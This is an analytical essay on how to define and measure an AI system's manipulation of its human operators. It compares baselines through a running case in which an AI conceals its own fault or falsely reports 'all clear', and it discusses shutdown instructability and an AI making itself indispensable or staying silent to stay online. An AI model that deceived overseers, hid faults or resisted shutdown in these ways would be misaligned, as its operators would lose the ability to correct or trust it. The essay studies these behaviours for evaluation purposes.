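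Including every fact doesn't solve the problem. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people discuss "full information" as though an ordinary person could have it with a few modifications. He thinks a being that really had it would be more like a god, and he imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain and concepts the real Carlsmith couldn't understand. Such a being's response to the fault would be a poor guide to what the operators would do.

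The order of the facts can matter too. A comment on Byrnes's essay about manipulation, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, includes a simple model in which each new experience shifts a person half as much as the one before. Suppose there are six true facts, three in favour of a correction and three against. Operators who hear the favourable ones first end up at

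1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 − 1/16 − 1/32 − 1/64 ≈ +0.77

and operators who hear the unfavourable ones first end up at −0.77. Real people are less tidy than this, but anyone who compares the operators with "informed" operators has to say who briefed them and how.

The company can make this judgement openly by writing the fact sheet before it installs the system, much as legislators list what sellers must disclose. At least the AI would then have no part in writing the standard it has to meet.

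### What people would conclude after long reflection

Byrnes considers a more ambitious baseline, the conclusions a person would reach on their own with infinite time and good circumstances for reflection. By this standard, an AI that pushes the person towards those conclusions is giving counsel, and one that pushes them away is manipulating them.

This avoids a major flaw in Harms's formula, which penalises a philosophy lesson as heavily as brainwashing. It also works well for the report and the lie. With unlimited time, the operators would go through the logs, find the fault and presumably correct it. The honest report brings them closer to that decision and the lie takes them further from it, so the report is no longer penalised for having a large effect.

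However, we need a starting point to judge whether the AI moved the operators "towards" anything. After a refusal, they correct 40 faults in 100. That is an improvement if they would have corrected 20 after hearing nothing, but a decline if they would have corrected 60 without a reporting system. We can use reflection to work out where the operators ought to end up, but we still need one of the old baselines to determine which way the AI moved them.

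Byrnes raises other doubts as open questions. A person with infinite time might go mad, so the result may not be well defined. If it is, we might not like it, and many people might never arrive at true beliefs. He also asks whether such an AI would be corrigible. The operators might want to switch the system off today, while it predicts that they would leave it on after a thousand years of thought. Talking them out of the shutdown would then count as counsel, and nobody could check the prediction.

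Carlsmith's examples help show where reflection is reliable. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot without consciousness. If he knew this, he would stop caring about it in that way. The operators make a similar mistake, since they want a working system and are wrong about whether they have one. Better information corrects such mistakes without anyone having to decide what Alfred or the operators should want.

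Changes in values are much less clear. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to them. Reading it might brainwash them or show them a more compelling way to live, and afterwards they would be sure it had done the second. We can't apply the standard without first deciding whether proper reflection includes reading this book, which is the question the standard was supposed to settle. One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. But people become attached to whatever town they grow up in, which hardly makes the attachment illegitimate. Some dangerous messages might also work only because of their content.

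Picking one set of preferences as the correct one doesn't guarantee that an AI will leave those preferences unchanged. Carroll and colleagues (2024) adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still judges everything by his original ambition.

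Another idea is to consult many possible future selves instead of a single reflective self. According to a tentative summary in the comments on Byrnes's essay, the Alignment Research Center has considered an AI that takes an action only if the person's long-term future selves would approve of it on the whole. These include the selves who would result from every other action the AI could have taken. An irresistible advertisement for paperclips would persuade the selves who saw it, but most selves would never see it and would hate a world full of paperclips. Similarly, operators who believed "all clear" might be content, but those who had received a report of the fault or found it in an audit would object to the lie.

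The result depends on how much weight each possible action gets. In the commenter's example, one experience would raise a person's concern for cats by 1, and nothing would lower it. If having the experience and never having it are weighted equally, the person's concern should rise by 0.5. One could defend giving less weight to an experience that is strange and complicated to arrange, and the concern would then rise less. The commenter also guesses that the scheme would produce garbage with extremely capable AIs if it relied only on future humans to judge.

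### Several baselines at once

If no single baseline is right, the company could use several and trust the verdicts on which they agree. This fails badly in the running case. Here are the results for the three baselines that seem to keep the AI out of the matter (no AI report, silence and refusal), again with a flag for any influence above 0.25 in either direction:

| What the AI does | Flags out of three | Average size of influence |
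|---|---|---|
| Reports the fault honestly | 3 | 0.55 |
| Falsely reassures the operators | 2 | 0.35 |
| Stays silent | 1 | 0.20 |
| Refuses to comment | 0 | 0.13 |

If the company flags only what all three baselines flag, it flags the honest report but not the lie. A majority rule flags both, and so does a rule that requires only one baseline to flag something. Averaging also fails, because it ranks the report as the most manipulative of the four and refusal as the least.

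Agreement between measurements is reassuring only if their errors are unrelated. These three baselines share an error, which is that the operators never learn about the fault from the AI. The baselines' average probability of a correction is 0.40, which is closer to 0.05 than to 0.95. A fourth baseline that leaves operators uninformed, such as an AI that abstains, would probably make the agreement look stronger without making it more reliable.

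With the honest report added as a fourth baseline, the report and the lie now have three flags each, and the lie has the larger average influence, at 0.49 against 0.41. But the company could get almost any ranking it liked by choosing which baselines to add, so deciding which baselines to count is a value judgement.

Results from several baselines are more useful when they are reported separately. The lie has an influence of −0.15 compared with silence and −0.90 compared with an honest report, so silence would have caused most of the same harm. Averaging the two figures would hide this.

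### Letting the principal set the limit

If choosing a standard requires a value judgement, perhaps the person affected should make it. One reader of Harms's proposal suggested that an instruction should imply an appropriate amount of influence. Someone who asks an AI to teach them philosophy expects to change their mind about a few things, so the AI should neither steer them with carefully chosen explanations nor try to keep their opinions where they were. Suppose it could teach five courses, which would shift the student's views by 0, 4, 5, 6 and 30 points. It should choose one near 5, and ask the student how much influence they want if it isn't sure.

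In the running case, the operators could tell the system to report every fault it finds, and they would then have asked for the influence its reports have. They could also accept silence at weekends in return for fewer interruptions, without treating that silence as neutral, as long as they knew roughly how many faults they would miss.

But the reader's version relies on what is "typical", which is another baseline. If most of the available philosophy courses are slanted, an AI with a typical amount of influence will be slanted too. Harms found the suggestion promising but worried that an AI could misuse the influence it was allowed. He imagined a propagandist who rewards AIs for giving their principals certain values. An AI teaching philosophy could use any allowed influence it had left for the propagandist's purposes, so the principal has to limit the kind of influence as well as the amount.

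In the comments on Byrnes's essay, one reader argues that influence becomes guidance, therapy or coaching when people agree to it. Another replies that some people who agree to therapy later feel the therapist manipulated them, because consent rests on a prediction about the therapist that may turn out to be wrong. A third would ask which ways of changing their minds people trust in advance. For example, many people don't want to try heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, so they wouldn't accept the judgement of their future, addicted selves. Byrnes considers this a helpful way to talk about the problem but not a precise definition.

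The AI may also have influenced the principal before the principal sets the limit. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. She does end up satisfied, and she approves of what it did. Asking her again every year wouldn't help, because she may simply confirm her changed preferences. Similarly, after a year of hearing "all clear", the operators might decide that fault reports aren't worth an interruption.

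Setting the limit before deploying the AI prevents this but creates the opposite problem. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences at the start. If he approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. A company has to decide how often its operators may revise the limit, and it would be sensible to involve people who don't rely on the AI's reports, such as outside auditors. Consent is valuable here, but somebody has to decide whose consent counts and when.

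### Whether people can still control the AI

Carey and Everitt set a standard for the condition in which an AI leaves its human overseer. They define an AI as "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: whenever the human requests shutdown, the AI shuts down.
- Vigilance: whenever E[U | human's information] < E[U if shut down | human's information], the human requests shutdown.
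- Caution: E[U if shut down] ≥ 0.

U is the human's utility, and the expectations take the AI's actual policy into account. An AI that meets these conditions can't leave the human with negative expected utility. If continuing is worse than shutting down given the human's information, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient AI complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. Either way, the human does at least as well on average as with a shutdown, and caution guarantees that the expected utility of a shutdown is at least zero.

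Suppose a working system is worth 2 points to the operators, a faulty one costs them 5, and shutting it down is worth 0. If p is the probability of a fault, letting the system run is worth

2(1 − p) − 5p = 2 − 7p

so vigilant operators shut it down once p exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. After silence from an AI that reports only good news, p was 0.56, and they should shut it down. If they read nothing into the silence and leave the system running, this standard flags the AI even though their beliefs haven't changed. It is the best answer so far to that kind of concealment.

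The third condition, caution, closes a loophole by ruling out an AI that makes itself indispensable. Suppose the AI has gradually taken over work that nobody else can do, so that the operators now lose 3 points by switching it off. Vigilant operators then needn't request shutdown until p exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71, so a 56% chance of a fault is no longer enough to require it.

Vigilance still allows other kinds of influence. If an AI never speaks, its silence isn't evidence of a fault. The operators' probability of a fault stays at 0.2, so they can leave the system running and still be vigilant, although they miss the same faults as before. A vigilant human can also request shutdown too often, so an AI that raised constant false alarms could pass. Carey and Everitt point out that an AI could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. The cure would be valuable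 enough for a vigilant human to let the AI continue.

An advantage of this approach is that testers don't need to look inside the AI or assume that it has intentions. But they do have to test it with the people who will use it, because the same AI might keep one team vigilant and not another.

The value judgement is in U, the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt admit that anyone who knew U could build an AI to maximise it, which would make instructions much less useful. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human. To encourage caution, they suggest penalties that favour small or reversible effects, but such penalties usually bring back a comparison with inaction. Somebody also has to decide what counts as zero utility. Carey and Everitt call zero a "neutral" level and note that one can shift the scale so that it stands for whatever level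 is required. A company could therefore make its AI look cautious by setting the required level very low.

### Judging the process

The remaining approach is to judge how the AI influenced people rather than how much. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as a process that succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens that scrutiny, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes much the same distinction between reasons that a person can consciously evaluate and influence that often hides the influencer's aims.

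A test for falsehood works very well for separating the honest report from the lie, and it needs no threshold for the size of the influence. An auditor can compare "all clear" with the system's logs and show that it was false, whatever the operators would have done after silence or a refusal. The operators can also check the claim in the honest report.

Silence is much harder to judge in this way because it contains nothing false. It may be covert, since the operators don't know the AI is holding something back, but covertness is hard to measure even when there is a message. In their 2023 review, Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system tried to change them may prompt them to say yes. They suggest measuring how well people understand the system instead, although its designers may not fully understand it either.

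*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes a definition that seems better suited to silence. It requires an intention to change a decision, an incentive to do so, and a belief that one can plausibly deny it. The incentive may come from another person or process, so a supplier's wish to keep its product online would count. An AI that kept quiet about a fault in order to stay online might well meet all three conditions, since its supplier could say that nobody had asked. But an AI that stayed silent without any aim would not meet the definition, even though the operators would miss just as many faults. The definition also still relies on some comparison, because it requires an intention to "change" a decision.

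Someone also has to decide which ways of influencing people are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues mention an earlier definition, based partly on whether an AI bypasses rational deliberation, that might wrongly label a story harmful because it plays on the reader's emotions. Sometimes a fault report should also frighten its reader.

A more principled test is whether the AI is optimising for a particular conclusion. Under it, the AI would provide relevant information but have no stake in what people end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this test has considerable merit and matches ordinary intuitions about manipulation. He rejects it because he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover surprising truths and explain them to people. A good teacher notices where students are confused and tries another explanation, which is already optimising for what they end up believing. Since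 beliefs and desires are entangled, this also affects what they want. He expects an AI that didn't care whether anyone understood it to be incomprehensible and unhelpful.

He is right about explanation. The faulty system should try to make its report understood, and if the operators misread the first version, it should write a clearer one. One partial answer is to ask whether the AI would work just as hard for the opposite conclusion if it were true. An honest system tries to convince the operators that it has a fault when it does and that it is working properly when it is, whereas the lying system reports "all clear" in both cases. This test allows an AI to optimise for accurate beliefs. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests further limits. The AI could mainly try to improve people's understanding of the questions they have asked, without planning for what they will then do. If it disagreed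 with a decision, it would say so openly in a note rather than slant its account to change the outcome.

These answers suit questions of fact, such as whether the system has a fault. They help less when an AI discusses what people should value, because those questions may have no true answer. Byrnes also thinks people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they dislike it. He notes that books have titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, but their authors would never have put "manipulate" in the title. He fears that a capable AI with a rule against manipulation might gradually shift people's norms while counting everything it did as helpful advice.

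### A practical minimum

A company has to assess its AI before philosophers agree on a standard, but it can avoid the worst mistakes with fairly little effort. First, it should describe the baseline in enough detail for someone else to recreate it. "No AI" isn't enough, because readers need to know whether the system was absent or present but silent, what the operators expected from it, and whether they were still doing full audits.

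Second, it should report results under at least two baselines, at least one of which should give people the information they need. One suitable pair would be no AI report and an honest report. The first shows whether the operators would be better off without the system, and the second shows what they lose when it isn't candid. Silence and refusal would be a worse pair because the operators lack the report in both. The company should publish the correction rate under each condition as well as the differences, so that readers can make other comparisons.

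Third, it should score silence and refusal as actions. In the running case, it could plant known faults in test copies of the system and randomly assign the AI to report each fault, refuse to comment on it or stay silent about it. With 100 faults in each group, the 20-point difference between silence and refusal would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The company should also log each time the deployed system had information about a fault and didn't pass it on. If it reports that silence has no influence, it should say whether anyone measured this or the figure is zero only because silence was the baseline.
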